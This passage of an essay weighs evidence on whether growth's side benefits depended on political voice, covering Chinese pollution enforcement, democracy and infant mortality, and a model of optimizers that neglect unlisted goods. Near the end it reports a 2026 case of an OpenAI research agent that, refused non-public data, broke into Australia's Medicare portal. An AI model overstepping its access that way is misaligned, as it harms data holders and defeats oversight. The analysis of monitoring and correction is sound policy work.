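Other details make the incentive explanation more convincing. Pollution at the borders fell faster where the leaders on both sides were 60 or younger and so still had a good chance of promotion. New paper mills, which belonged to an industry with about 2.5% of industrial output and a third of industrial COD, opened further from the border stations than before, while their distance from other stations hardly changed. And petroleum, lead, mercury and phenol, which are more dangerous to health than COD but did not count towards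 promotion, showed no extra improvement at the borders. (Kahn and colleagues also treat a rise in dissolved oxygen there as a sign of worse pollution. More oxygen normally means cleaner water, so this result probably supports their finding about COD.)

Officials were similarly selective about factories. According to the University of Chicago's *Using Political Incentives to Fight Pollution is Costly and Inefficient*, they enforced water rules more strictly on firms that the central government tracked, and untracked firms went on polluting. Still, economists who studied the gradual spread of water-quality reviews estimate that the reviews reduced deaths from digestive cancers by 7%, and reduced counties' rate of economic growth by nearly as large a proportion.

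People downstream got cleaner water because the central government changed what it rewarded, not because they had gained a vote or any new right to sue. The improvement was limited to the pollutant on the list.

### Public and private complaints

The central government could rely on complaints as well as targets, because Chinese citizens report pollution in large numbers. It opened a national hotline for complaints in 2006 and later a website. Local environmental bureaus also have official accounts on Weibo, a social media platform like Twitter. *Does the Squeaky Wheel Get More Grease?* (Buntaine, Greenstone and colleagues, 2024) used these channels to test whether officials respond more to a complaint that other people can see.

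The experiment covered 24,620 large plants that produced over 75% of China's industrial emissions. Monitors at each plant sent hourly readings to the government, which had published them since 2013, so anyone could see when a plant broke its limits. In 2019, more than a third did so at least once. The researchers accompanied inspectors and learned that almost all large firms already owned the equipment needed to meet the limits, but sometimes switched it off to save energy.

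The researchers divided the plants at random. Volunteers made no complaints about one seventh of them. For five sevenths, a volunteer complained privately after a violation, through the hotline, the website, a direct message to the bureau or a telephone call to the firm. For the remaining seventh, a volunteer posted the complaint on Weibo and tagged the local bureau. The private and public complaints were worded as similarly as possible. Between May and December 2020, volunteers made 2,941 complaints, each about a violation that graduate students had first checked by hand.

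| Type of complaint | Violations per 10,000 plant-days | Difference from no complaint |
|---|---|---|
| None | 94 | |
| Private | 71 | −24% |
| Public | 36 | −62% |

Public complaints also lowered the concentration of sulphur dioxide in the plants' emissions by 12.2% and of COD by 3.7%. Private complaints had much smaller effects on both, too small to distinguish from zero. Whether a private complaint went to the government or to the firm made no detectable difference.

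Buntaine and colleagues tested whether officials responded to complaints by moving inspectors away from other factories. They exposed 95% of plants to complaints in some cities and 70% in others. Plants that nobody complained about did not pollute detectably more in the 95% cities. A separate network of monitors recorded about 3.5% less sulphur dioxide in the air in those cities, although this estimate is imprecise.

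A public complaint gave the bureau the same information as a private one, so the difference was probably that others could read it. To test this, the researchers paid a marketing company to add about ten likes and shares to half of the public posts, which otherwise received fewer than one on average. Bureaus replied to 15.5% of the ordinary posts. The extra attention raised their chance of replying by about 40%, doubled the length of their replies, and made an inspection nearly 65% more likely. Ten likes are very few on a platform with hundreds of millions of users, so officials seem to have been watching for the earliest signs of trouble.

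Buntaine and colleagues estimate that violations across China would fall by more than half if each one drew a public complaint. This assumes that officials would take complaints as seriously once they became common. They might, but an online post alarms officials partly because it could be the start of something unusual, and they could get used to constant complaints.

### Whether officials were answering the public

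China's record can support the view that a capable state delivers better health, safety and air alongside growth without political voice. The central government set the emission limits, built the monitors, and made provincial leaders care about rivers that flowed out of their provinces. But it may have done all this because it feared public anger, which reached it by routes other than elections.

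The experiment supports public anger as an explanation for the enforcement of pollution limits. The state had already set the limits and supplied the equipment and information, but many firms still broke the limits until somebody complained publicly. Regulators told the researchers that preventing unrest was a main aim of their work, and that several directors of local bureaus had lost their jobs because of unrest over pollution. Officials therefore had a known reason to fear protest, which meets the test that the power to change a decision must be identifiable beforehand.

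In half of the private Weibo messages, volunteers threatened to take the matter to a higher level of government. The threat had no detectable effect, so fear that the bureaus' superiors would hear about the violation does not seem to explain the results. But fear of the public is hard to separate completely from fear of superiors, because only a bureau director's superiors can dismiss him, and they do so because they regard unrest as a failure. The public's leverage therefore depends on the central government, which could weaken it by deleting posts or by no longer punishing officials for protests.

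The experiment provides much less evidence about why the central government wanted clean air and water. Pollution had caused growing protests in the late 1990s and early 2000s, shortly before the government began to set environmental targets for local officials. Public anger may therefore have prompted the targets, but the leadership may also have acted because it had become richer, better informed about the damage and worried about the cost of sick workers.

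Evidence about hidden harms could help separate these explanations. Anyone can see smog and smell a foul river, but hardly anyone notices mercury in the water until people fall ill. If the government acts mainly to prevent protest, it would clean up the visible harms first and leave the hidden ones until they cause a scandal. The plan that began in 2011 added targets for some of the dangerous pollutants that the previous plan had left out. If these pollutants fell as fast as COD had, in provinces where nobody had protested about them, that would be good evidence that the state protects people without being pressed.

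Censorship offers another test of public pressure. Suppose officials in some cities began deleting complaints about pollution while the central government's targets and monitors stayed the same everywhere. If violations then rose in those cities, public pressure had been preventing violations that the targets could not prevent alone.

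## Income, public spending and democracy across countries

Life expectancy rose in China while the country was poor and held no elections, so neither a high income nor a vote is always necessary for longer lives. But one country cannot show what usually happens, so researchers have compared many to find out how far survival depends on income, public spending and democracy. An earlier argument concerned only England, where industrial growth began and where national records of deaths go back to the 1830s.

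### McKeown and Szreter on England

The physician Thomas McKeown argued by elimination that better diets explained the fall in British deaths. Most of the fall since the mid-nineteenth century was in infectious diseases, and doctors could cure few of these before the 1930s. Clean water and sewers could explain why fewer people died of cholera and typhoid. But the largest share of the fall came from tuberculosis, which spreads mainly through the air, and deaths from it had already dropped a long way when the first effective drug arrived in 1947. McKeown concluded that people resisted infection better because growth had given them more to eat.

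An argument by elimination fails if the list of causes is incomplete or the records are wrong. The historian Simon Szreter objected in 1988 that deaths recorded as bronchitis and pneumonia were rising while tuberculosis was declining, although better food should have reduced all three. Doctors may also have confused the diseases, in which case part of the recorded fall in tuberculosis came from deaths being labelled differently.

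Szreter argues in *Health and Wealth* that rapid growth at first made industrial towns more dangerous. People who moved there for higher wages often faced higher death rates. By the 1830s and 1840s, mortality in most of these towns was probably higher than at any time in the previous century, and smallpox had returned after vaccination had almost eliminated it. Government officials published the death rates and called the deaths preventable, so ignorance cannot explain why towns let this happen. Szreter argues that wealth improved health only when politics made towns spend it on their residents.

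Davenport (2021), in *Mortality, migration and epidemiological change in English cities, 1600-1870*, tests whether industrialisation made towns less healthy. She finds that urban mortality fell between about 1750 and 1820, especially among infants. Deaths at ages one to four fell until 1830, then rose abruptly in the middle of the century. She thinks changes in breastfeeding and in specific infections explain these patterns better than sanitation or poverty does. If she is right, health worsened later than the first factories appeared, and food and sanitation explain less than McKeown and Szreter supposed.

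In *Health, Economy, State and Society in Modern Britain*, Szreter describes how the Elizabethan Poor Laws taxed property in every parish to support people in need. By the seventeenth century England had become the first nation to stop having famine deaths, although it was in no way a democracy. But in 1834 Parliament made relief much harsher, and spending on it fell from about 2% of national income to 1%. About a fifth of men, all of them property holders, had elected that Parliament, so the poor could not use elections to defend the protection they had gained without the vote.

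McKeown's claim that medical treatment did little before the 1930s has held up better than his claim about food, which most historians now see as only one of several causes. Szreter's view that growth does not bring health by itself has also held up, but his account of the politics is less certain. He says that towns invested in sanitation after the electorate widened in 1869, but Chapman found that spending grew more slowly where the poor had gained votes.

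### How much a rise in income lowers infant deaths

The strongest evidence that income improves health comes from *Wealthier is Healthier* (1996), by the economists Lant Pritchett and Lawrence Summers. Rich countries have fewer infant deaths, but that could be because healthy people produce more, or because good government improves both health and income. Pritchett and Summers first looked at changes within countries, which removes the effect of lasting differences between them. They then used instrumental variables, which change income but have no other connection with health. For example, when the world price of copper rises, a copper exporter gets richer for reasons unrelated to its health care. If infant deaths fall after such events, income is the likely cause.

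They estimated that in developing countries the long-run elasticity of infant and child mortality with respect to income is between −0.2 and −0.4. An elasticity is the percentage change in one thing for each 1% change in another. Writing it as ε,

new mortality = old mortality × (new income ÷ old income)^ε

In a country with 500,000 births a year, suppose 100 of every 1,000 babies die in their first year. If income rises by 10%, infant mortality falls to between 96.3 and 98.1 per thousand, so about 900 to 1,900 fewer babies die each year. Pritchett and Summers calculated that more than half a million children in the developing world died in 1990 alone because of poor economic performance in the 1980s.

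The same elasticity implies that income cannot explain most of the long fall in child deaths. Average income worldwide is roughly five times what it was in 1950. If the elasticity holds for such a large change, this growth would have reduced child mortality from 25% to between 13% and 18%. Actual child mortality is now about 4%.

The estimate also doesn't show how the extra income saved children. Families receive part of the money from a copper boom, but the government takes another part in taxes and may spend it on clinics. Some of the instruments are also less convincing than export prices. One was the gap between the official and black-market exchange rates, which tends to be wide in badly governed countries, where clinics may also be badly run.

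### Longer lives at the same income

In 1975 the demographer Samuel Preston plotted countries' life expectancy against their income per person in the 1900s, the 1930s and the 1960s. In each period the curve was steep among poor countries and nearly flat among rich ones. The curve also moved upward, so life expectancy was higher in the 1960s than it had been in countries with the same income in the 1930s.

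Suppose that a country had a life expectancy of 40 in the 1930s, when countries with 50% higher incomes had a life expectancy of 43. By the 1960s the country has reached that higher income, and its life expectancy is 55. Income explains three of the 15 extra years, and the upward shift in the curve relating life expectancy to income explains the other 12. Preston estimated that higher incomes produced only 10–25% of the rise in world life expectancy between the 1930s and the 1960s.

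The remaining 75–90% includes everything that lengthened lives at a given income, such as vaccines, antibiotics, the spraying of malarial mosquitoes and the public programmes that delivered them. Preston's result is therefore good evidence against income as the main cause, but it does not separate the effects of knowledge from those of politics. Schooling matters too. *Sharp drop in under-five mortality and associated factors in Burkina Faso* cites a study by Gakidou and colleagues that attributed 51% of the fall in under-five deaths between 1970 and 2009 to women's education. That share overlaps with those of income and politics, because schools cost money and educating girls is partly a political decision.

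Sudhir Anand and Martin Ravallion (1993) found that, across 22 developing countries, people lived longer where average income was higher. But the link between average income and life expectancy disappeared when they controlled for the extent of poverty and public health spending per person.

Growth could still lengthen lives, depending on who received the income and what it paid for. Average income might rise by $100 in each of two countries. In one, the whole gain goes to a few mine owners. In the other, poor farmers get half, and taxes on the rest pay for vaccinations. Anand and Ravallion's result suggests that lives would get longer in the second country but hardly at all in the first. However, their sample had only 22 countries, so a few unusual ones could have produced much of the pattern. Governments that spend generously on health may also run better schools, which could also lengthen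 lives.

Later research supports a modest role for public spending. Gallet and Doucouliagos combined estimates from many studies and corrected for the tendency of striking results to get published. They estimated that 10% more health spending lowers mortality by about 1.3%. *Socioeconomic, institutional, environmental, and demographic determinants of population health* covers 90 developing countries from 2002 to 2018. In its results, effective government is consistently associated with fewer infant deaths, while the estimates for government health spending are less stable. Spending presumably saves fewer lives where clinics lack staff or medicine.

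### Recent evidence on democracy

If growth saves lives partly through public budgets, it matters who controls those budgets. The most recent general review, Democracy Action Lab's *The Influence of Democracy on Health Outcomes* (2025), concludes that democracy improves health independently of national wealth, mainly after a country has been democratic for a long time. The review, part of a Stanford series called The Case for Democracy, presents selected works instead of counting them all.

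In *Democracy and Population Health* (2020), James McGuire examined 146 quantitative studies that used democracy to predict health. Democracy was beneficial in 58% of them, had no detectable association with health in 21%, was beneficial only in some analyses in 18%, and was harmful in 3%. This favours democracy, but less strongly than the percentages suggest, because many of the studies analyse the same countries in the same years and so are not independent tests.

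Newer methods produce a much smaller average effect. *Revisiting the effect of democracy on population health* (Vu, 2025) compared 84 countries that became democratic between 1960 and 2010 with 39 that never did.

| What Vu adjusts for | Effect on life expectancy | Effect on infant mortality |
|---|---|---|
| Neither income nor worldwide trends | +7% | −30% |
| Income and trade | +1.4% | −10% |
| Income, trade and worldwide trends | +0.7% | −1% |

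Infant deaths fell almost everywhere in these decades. Vu adjusts for such worldwide trends, estimating them from the countries that never became democratic. After this adjustment, the effect of democracy on infant deaths is barely distinguishable from zero. The effect on life expectancy is clearer but small, about five months in a country where life expectancy is 60.

The adjustment may remove too much of democracy's effect, because it leaves out the benefit of vaccines that democracies developed and autocracies then used. Benefits may also take decades to appear. Democracy Action Lab cites a study of three centuries of data in which only two-thirds of the fall in infant deaths came in the first thirty years after political liberalisation. But Vu's long-run estimate of democracy's effect on life expectancy is only about 1%.

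### African siblings born before and after democratisation

An average across the world can hide a large effect in one region. Kudamatsu (2007), in *Has Democratization Reduced Infant Mortality in Sub-Saharan Africa?*, used surveys in which women in 28 African countries listed all their children, including those who had died. He compared babies born to the same mother before and after her country became democratic.

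Comparing siblings separates democracy's effect on infant survival from changes in who the mothers are. If educated exiles return because a country has become democratic, and their babies are healthier than average, national infant mortality falls even if no mother's baby is any safer than before. Siblings have the same mother, although she is older when she has the later ones, and Kudamatsu adjusts for her age and for birth order.

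In the version published in 2012, infant mortality fell by about 12% after democratisation, or about 12 fewer deaths per 1,000 babies where 100 would otherwise have died. The article, which the blog DemocracySpot (2014) quotes, reports that the result holds after adjusting for income, war, foreign aid and each country's existing trend. With a couple of exceptions, infant mortality did not fall in the same way where a dictator held and won multiparty elections, or where one unelected ruler replaced another. This fits Schneider's conclusion from Brazil that elections must be fair before politicians will answer to voters.

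In 2026 Carmen Jacqueline Ho, Marie Christelle Mabeu and Roland Pongou extended the sibling comparison to 3.8 million African births between 1960 and 2016. According to PoliSciData's *Democracy Narrows Infant Mortality Gap in Africa, Study Shows*, they found that democracy narrowed the gap in death rates between twins, who are more likely to die, and babies born singly. They suggest that democratic governments provided more basic services, which helped the most fragile babies most. But the gap would also narrow if both death rates fell by the same percentage. For example, if 200 of every 1,000 twins and 80 of every 1,000 single babies died, a 10% fall in both rates would reduce the gap from 120 to 108 deaths per 1,000.

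How a country becomes democratic may also matter. *Democracy Matters for Child Health* cites research in which child mortality fell after transitions that protesters brought about, but not after violent ones. The reason could be that people who have organised once keep putting pressure on the new government, or that the fighting in violent transitions destroys clinics.

### The autocracies missing from the data

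Simple comparisons make democracy look far better than Vu's estimates do. A 2003 study by Navia and Zweifel, which Democracy Action Lab cites, put infant mortality at 22.6 per thousand births in democracies and 58.8 in dictatorships. But the political scientist Michael Ross, in *Is Democracy Good for the Poor?* (2006), showed that studies of this question tended to leave out autocracies that had performed well. Studies that adjust for income cannot include countries that publish no income figures, and several of the missing countries had low child mortality.

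In a hypothetical group of ten autocracies, six publish income figures and average 70 infant deaths per thousand births. The other four publish no income figures and average 30. If democracies average 40, a researcher who drops those four finds a gap of 30 deaths per thousand births. All ten autocracies average 54, so the true gap is 14.

Ross estimated the missing figures from other information about each country, repeating the process several times so that the results would reflect the uncertainty of the estimates. He also adjusted for lasting differences between countries and for worldwide changes over time. With these adjustments, he found that democracy had little or no effect on infant and child mortality. Democracies did spend more on health and education, but the benefits seemed to go mostly to people with middle and high incomes. Surveys from 45 developing countries showed that richer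 households gained more from public health services in both democracies and non-democracies.

This is a problem for the political voice explanation, since poor people are a large part of the electorate in a poor country. They may vote less, or vote for candidates who offer favours instead of clinics. But in Brazil, less educated mothers seem to have benefited when poor people's votes began to count, so the problem is not universal.

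Ross later returned to the question with two colleagues in *Where has democracy helped the poor* (Ramos, Flores and Ross, 2020), which estimated the effect of each country's transition to democracy separately. It found that the transition reduced child deaths in 21 countries, increased them in eight and had no measurable effect in 32, so the average effect was close to zero. Transitions usually helped in Europe, helped or made no difference in Africa and Asia, and made no difference or did harm in Latin America. None of the common theories about when democracy helps could explain this pattern. The method relies on each country's earlier trend, so a war or an economic collapse around the time of the transition could distort the estimate for that country.

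### Adding up years of democracy

If institutions take decades to develop, the present form of government may matter less than how long a country has been democratic. Bollyky, Templin and colleagues (2019), in *The relationships between democratic experience, adult health, and cause-specific mortality*, therefore measured accumulated democratic experience in 170 countries. They scored each country every year by multiplying its ratings for the right to vote, free and fair elections, elected officials, freedom of association and freedom of expression. A country rated 0.9 on each of the five would score 0.59, but only 0.07 if its rating for free and fair elections dropped to 0.1. They then added up the yearly scores since 1900, giving slightly less weight to earlier years.

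In a separate test, they looked at 15 countries that became democratic between 1980 and 2000. They compared each with a weighted mixture of autocracies that had resembled it in income, schooling, child mortality and the share of people living in cities. Ten years after the transition, life expectancy at age 15, excluding deaths from HIV, was 3% higher than in the mixture. For a fifteen-year-old who could otherwise expect another 55 years, that is a gain of about a year and eight months.

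This estimate may be too high, because all 15 countries stayed democratic until at least 2015, and democracies that fail to improve people's lives may be more likely to collapse and so be missing from the sample. The researchers' analysis of accumulated experience was not limited to countries that stayed democratic. There, the association with deaths from injuries and from non-communicable diseases, such as heart disease and cancer, disappeared when they removed free and fair elections from the score. Like Kudamatsu's result, this suggests that elections improve health only when the ruler can lose them.

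Democratic experience explained more of the change in deaths from heart disease, cancer and road accidents than GDP did. Bollyky and colleagues think this is because foreign donors have paid mainly to fight infections and to save mothers and children, so autocracies could improve in those areas without pressure from their own people. Ethiopia, Myanmar, Rwanda and Uganda were among the world's least democratic countries and its largest recipients of health aid, and life expectancy in each rose by ten years or more between 1996 and 2016. The Oxford political scientist Maya Tudor likewise finds no democratic advantage in immunisation or in preventing diarrhoea, both of which donors have supported for decades.

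Foreign aid may therefore explain why democracy seems to do more for adults than for children. It is also evidence against the claim that political voice is always necessary. Many donor governments answer to voters, but Rwandan parents were not among those voters and benefited without any power over the people who paid.

### Income as a cause and an effect of democracy

Rich countries are more likely to be democratic than poor ones. *Does democracy cause growth* cites several papers claiming that democracy follows a rise in income. If so, a study that ignores income credits democracy with saving lives that higher income saved. Researchers usually address this by comparing countries with the same income, or by following each country over time and adjusting for its growth.

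Adjusting for income understates democracy's effect on health if democracy also raises income. Suppose elections prevent five infant deaths per thousand births by improving clinics, and another three by speeding up growth. A study that adjusts for income will find an effect of five, although the total effect is eight. McGuire describes the same problem with good governance. Democracy may be one of its causes, so adjusting for governance can hide some of democracy's effect.

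*Democracy Does Cause Growth* (2019), by Daron Acemoglu and colleagues, estimates that democracy raises GDP per person by about 20% over 25 years. Countries often become democratic during a slump, so their later growth could be just a recovery, but the study adjusts for this. By Pritchett and Summers' elasticity, a 20% rise in income would lower infant mortality by 4–7%. The lives saved would count as evidence for both growth and democracy, because democracy would have saved them by raising incomes.

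Other economists doubt that democracy still raises growth. Narita (2025), in *Democracy and Growth in the 21st Century*, finds that democracy has slowed growth since 2000, partly because many democracies turned to protectionism. If so, studies that adjust for income would exaggerate democracy's benefit in recent decades, because they leave out the lives lost to slower growth.

The dispute over adjusting for income matters little for Vu's estimates. When Vu adjusts for worldwide trends but not for income, the effect on life expectancy is 0.8% instead of 0.7%, and the effect on infant mortality is still below 2% and statistically indistinguishable from zero. Bollyky and colleagues find no correlation between increases in democratic experience and GDP per person from 1995 to 2015, so growth is unlikely to explain their results for adults. Kudamatsu's 12% estimate also holds when he adjusts for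 income, and if democracy made African countries grow faster, the full effect would be larger.

Democracy's small average effect on infant deaths worldwide and its larger effect in Africa therefore hold up despite both problems, but the large gap between democracies and dictatorships in simple comparisons does not. Pritchett and Summers' evidence that higher income reduces infant deaths also remains credible, since a rise in export prices does not depend on whether a country holds elections. But their evidence includes the effects of what both governments and families did with the money, and Anand and Ravallion's results suggest that what governments did mattered a great deal.

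## Why the comparison with growth may fail for an AI system

Democracy has only a small average effect on infant deaths, but votes, unions and pollution laws did produce some of the co-benefits of growth. This raises a doubt about using the history of growth as evidence about artificial intelligence (AI). As an argument, it runs:

1. Some omitted costs of growth shrank because affected people could change what firms and governments pursued.
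2. Affected people would have no such power over an AI system that they could not correct.
3. A good record that depended on correction is poor evidence about cases without it.
4. Therefore, the record of growth does not show that the omitted costs of such a system would stay small.

Such a system might be harmless, but the history of growth would not be a reason to expect that.

Premise 1 is limited to "some" because the evidence supports nothing stronger. Child survival improved in China without elections, and the air in American cities got cleaner partly because natural gas became cheap. A defender of the argument from growth can reply that AI would bring similar benefits. For example, a system that a drug company ran purely for profit might still discover a cheap vaccine. This is fair, but it does not show that such benefits would outweigh the harms that nobody corrected. In the American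 South, for example, enslaved children went hungry while cotton output multiplied.

Premise 2 applies only to a system that affected people cannot correct even indirectly. At present they can sometimes correct a system through the company that built it. This requires people to have some power over the company, and the company to have enough control over its system to change what it does. A company might lack that control even if it obeys every law, and a company with perfect control might still ignore the people its system harms.

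### What happens to goods the target omits

Suppose a town divides a budget of 10 between output, x, and safety, y, and its welfare is √x + √y. Each extra unit of either good then adds less welfare than the one before. The best choice is an even split, which gives √5 + √5 ≈ 4.47. An optimizer that maximizes only output spends nothing on safety, because that money could buy more output. It spends all 10 on output, and welfare falls to √10 ≈ 3.16.

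Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, prove a general version of this result. In their model, a person always wants more of several goods but can include only some of them in the target they give a robot (the paper's word for any AI system). Resources are limited, so once they are all in use, more of one good means less of another. Each good also has a minimum below which it cannot fall. The robot improves its target as far as these limits allow.

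If the robot ever reaches a final state, every good that the person did not mention is at its minimum. If safety, for example, were still above its minimum, the robot could trade a little of it for more output and do better on its target, so it would not yet have finished.

A minimum is not always a disaster, as the paper acknowledges. A second theorem gives the conditions under which the person's losses have no limit. First, any large enough change to the world must be either impossible or bad for her, which tends to happen when each extra unit of a good is worth less than the last. Second, at least one omitted good must be able to fall far enough. In the town, safety cannot fall below zero, so the optimizer leaves welfare at 3.16 and no lower, but a harm that can keep growing has no such floor.

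The harm from an incomplete target may also come late. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give the example of a company that ranks posts for its users. Advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community matter equally. Because users' attention is limited, the squares of the four scores can add up to no more than 100. Suppose the scores start at 1, 1, 7 and 7, a total of 16, and the company's system pursues only the first two. It might at first bring all four to 5, a total of 20. If it continues, it ends with about 7 for each of the first two and nothing for the others, a total of 14. Someone who checked halfway through would find that pursuing the incomplete target had made things better.

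The model assumes that taking resources away from safety always leaves more for output, which makes it a poor description of much economic history. A mine owner whose miners get hurt, for example, may end up with less coal. Suppose the town can produce nothing unless it spends at least 2 on safety. An optimizer that counts only output will then spend 8 on output and 2 on safety, and welfare will be 4.24, close to the best possible. The theorem therefore does not refute the argument from growth, because some co-benefits helped to raise output. But this protection lasts only while output depends on keeping workers safe, and it may disappear if machines do the work.

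### Whether growth makes up for the neglect

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also hold resources fixed, so their model leaves out growth. A defender of the argument from growth could say that a town that neglects safety will still be better off once it is rich enough. That depends on how far one good can replace the other. The table shows how doubling the town's budget affects welfare under the first formula and under a second one, √(xy).

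| Budget | Spent on output | Spent on safety | Welfare if √x + √y | Welfare if √(xy) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 5 | 4.47 | 5 |
| 10 | 10 | 0 | 3.16 | 0 |
| 20 | 20 | 0 | 4.47 | 0 |
| 20 | 10 | 10 | 6.32 | 10 |

With the first formula, growth raises the neglectful town to 4.47, the level it would have had without growth under an even split. Its residents are better off than they were at 3.16, so a comparison of before and after makes the neglect look harmless. But if a law had enforced an even split, they would have 6.32. The loss from neglect was 1.31 when the town was poor and is 1.85 now that it is rich. Most of the familiar evidence about growth compares before and after, so it can show a real improvement without showing how much people lost.

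In the second formula, each good is worthless without the other, so growth cannot raise welfare while y is zero, however large the budget becomes. Real goods vary in whether more of one can make up for a lack of another. For example, higher pay can compensate a worker for a noisy workshop, but not for the worker's own death.

### Changing the target along the way

The outcome changes if people can revise the target. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell let the person look at the world at regular intervals and then keep the robot's target, change it or switch the robot off. These checks are not enough on their own, because a wasteful robot could destroy a great deal of an omitted good for a tiny gain on its target. In the worst case, the person should therefore switch it off at once. To avoid this, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell assume an efficient robot, which gives up an omitted good only when doing so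 helps its target.

At each review, the person tells the robot to pursue the goods that would add most to her welfare per unit of resources. Suppose the town is spending 8 on output and 2 on safety. An extra unit spent on safety would add about twice as much welfare as one spent on output, so the residents tell the system to pursue safety alone. If they review it monthly and it moves one unit a month from output to safety, the split goes to 7 and 3, then 6 and 4, then 5 and 5, when they tell it to stop. Welfare rises from 4.24 to 4.47, although the target was incomplete at every step. If the system moves eight units a month, it spends the whole budget on safety before the first review, and welfare falls to 3.16.

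Improvement is guaranteed only if the system changes the world slowly compared with the time people take to react, and does not interfere when they try to change its target. The paper also considers another remedy, forbidding the system to alter any good that its target omits. Every gain on the target would then be a real gain, but such a system would be hard to build because the list of things to leave alone is long and partly unknown.

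Smoke laws and workers' compensation resemble these revisions, since each made owners take account of a harm they had ignored. But the model contains only one person, who cares about every good and decides on every revision. If a mill owner makes the revisions, he has no reason to include his neighbours' health. Political voice gives the neighbours a part in the decision. Like the mill owner, a company that retrains its AI system every week may keep the system useful to itself without correcting any harm to other people.

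### Law and custom behind a contract

People often work under incomplete instructions without causing disasters. In *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018) explain that nobody can write a complete contract, because some circumstances are impossible to foresee, others cost too much to describe, and a court cannot verify everything. They argue that the same is true of a reward function, the rule that scores an AI system's behaviour.

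Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield's main example is a worker whose contract pays her for each box she carries across a room. If a vase stands in the way, she walks around it, although the contract does not mention vases, because she knows that if she broke it she might have to pay for it, lose her job or feel ashamed. A robot rewarded only for moving boxes will knock the vase over. Adding a line about vases would not solve the problem, because whether breaking one is acceptable depends on the circumstances. It is acceptable if the boxes hold equipment that injured patients urgently need, unless the patients consider the vase sacred. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conjecture that AI systems will need some way to consult law and custom, as the worker does.

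Another argument comes from economists' work on jobs where only some of the results can be measured. If a school pays teachers by test scores, they may teach less creative problem-solving, so a fixed salary can be better. Similarly, if the Cato Institute is right that governments never pursued GDP wholeheartedly, those governments had more effort left for things GDP doesn't measure.

The vase is an easy case in one respect, because it presumably belongs to the employer, who can deduct its price from the worker's pay. A factory's neighbours have no contract with it. Courts and custom gave them some protection, but they often needed a new law. An AI system that faithfully learned the law and customs of an English mill town in 1850 would have learned to tolerate factory smoke.

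### Many optimizers, and systems that learn from people

An economy is made up of millions of households, firms and officials who pursue different things, and none of them can push output to its limit as the robot does in the model. The theorem is therefore a poor guide to economies. But if economies were never much like the robot, their history is also a poor guide to what the robot would do. This is a bigger problem for the argument from growth than for its critics, because the argument depends on that history more than the critics depend on the theorem.

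The objection would help the defenders of growth more if AI also came as many systems with different owners and targets, because these might keep one another in check. If one company's system pollutes a river where another company runs a fishery, the second company has a reason and the means to stop the first. But ten factories that pollute the same river do not protect the village downstream, because competition gives each of them a reason not to pay for a filter.

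A stronger objection is that AI systems already learn much of what Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield wanted them to consult. Developers train them on enormous amounts of human writing and then adjust them using people's judgements of their answers. Such a system can explain why nobody should break the vase, and its training reflects far more of what people care about than GDP does. It may also stop at a sensible point instead of pushing one measure to the limit. If so, the theorem is little help in predicting how it will behave.

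How much this helps affected people depends on whose judgements the developer collects and what those raters can see. Someone rating a report on medical spending can tell whether it is clear and accurate, but she may not know that the system broke into a website to get the figures, and the website's owner is not among the raters to object. The system may also be able to state a rule correctly and still break it while carrying out a task.

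### An OpenAI agent on an Australian health portal

Something like this happened in June 2026. OpenAI, the American company behind ChatGPT, had asked an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks by itself, to research medical spending. The agent was internal and lacked the usual safeguards of public models. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, based on emails and messages tabled in the Australian parliament, describes how the agent first failed to get non-public data from a government health institute. The agent then hacked into the statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance, and retrieved public and non-public data.

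| Date in 2026, Australian time | Event |
|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent enters the portal |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security staff record the breach while reviewing past runs |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails a public inbox at Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare |
| 11 September | Agency staff notice the email |
| 15 September | They confirm the weakness and take the portal offline |
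| 19 September | The prime minister's office learns of the breach |
| 6 October | An OpenAI executive apologises at a parliamentary hearing in Sydney |
| 10 November | The government announces new rules |

The known damage was small. OpenAI said it found no evidence of access to patients' records, and the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, called the direct implications minor. But the agent got around the portal's blocks. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* quotes Albanese as saying that it "didn't accept 'no' for an answer". The agent lacked the usual safeguards, so it is not a fair sample of the systems the public uses, but it does show that learning from human writing is not enough to make a system respect an obvious refusal.

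The delay matters more for the comparison with growth. The agent broke in within about an hour, but the Australian government heard about it 83 days later. For the last 29 of those days, OpenAI already had a written record of the breach. The company's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, agreed at the hearing that the breach might never have become known without OpenAI's email, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. People who live beside a foul river can smell it, and Chinese volunteers could look up hourly readings from each factory before they complained, but Australians could object to this intrusion only because the company that caused it told them.

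OpenAI was also free not to tell them. It and its rival Anthropic acknowledged to parliament that they could choose whether to give notice, according to a Reuters report in The Standard, *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*. OpenAI was not prosecuted either. Qubit's *Ausztrália AI-hatóságot állít fel* (2026), a Hungarian report that cites Australian media, says that OpenAI had probably committed no offence under existing law, and that the federal police opened no case because nobody had formally reported a crime. When reporters asked Albanese whether the company had escaped charges because it had not technically broken the law, he did not answer directly.

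Public anger still had some effect. Kwon flew from the United States to apologise, and told the hearing that OpenAI's response was "not good enough". Sam Altman, the head of the company, declined to appear (*OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare*, The Straits Times, 2026). Kwon also said that OpenAI now monitors models in real time during training and testing, with an alarm for unintended use of the internet. He credited this with letting the company warn the state of New South Wales about another hack within 48 hours (*OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*, KBC). If the monitoring works as he described, it shortens the time between a system's action and a chance to correct it, which is the condition that Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell identify. So far, the evidence for this comes mainly from OpenAI.

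Australians cannot vote for the American politicians who regulate OpenAI. Their own government has some leverage over AI companies, because the companies want to do business in Australia and want the country's copyright law relaxed. But the government also wants the companies to invest there, which gives the companies leverage too.

### What the law can require of developers

The Australian government plans to introduce legislation in 2027 that would create an AI safety regulator, with independent tests of models and significant penalties for companies that break the rules. It accepted all 18 recommendations of a review it commissioned after the breach but has not published the full report. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) describes one suggestion, a "failure to prevent" offence. A company would commit it if a model it developed engaged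 in harmful conduct and the company had not taken reasonable steps to prevent the harm.

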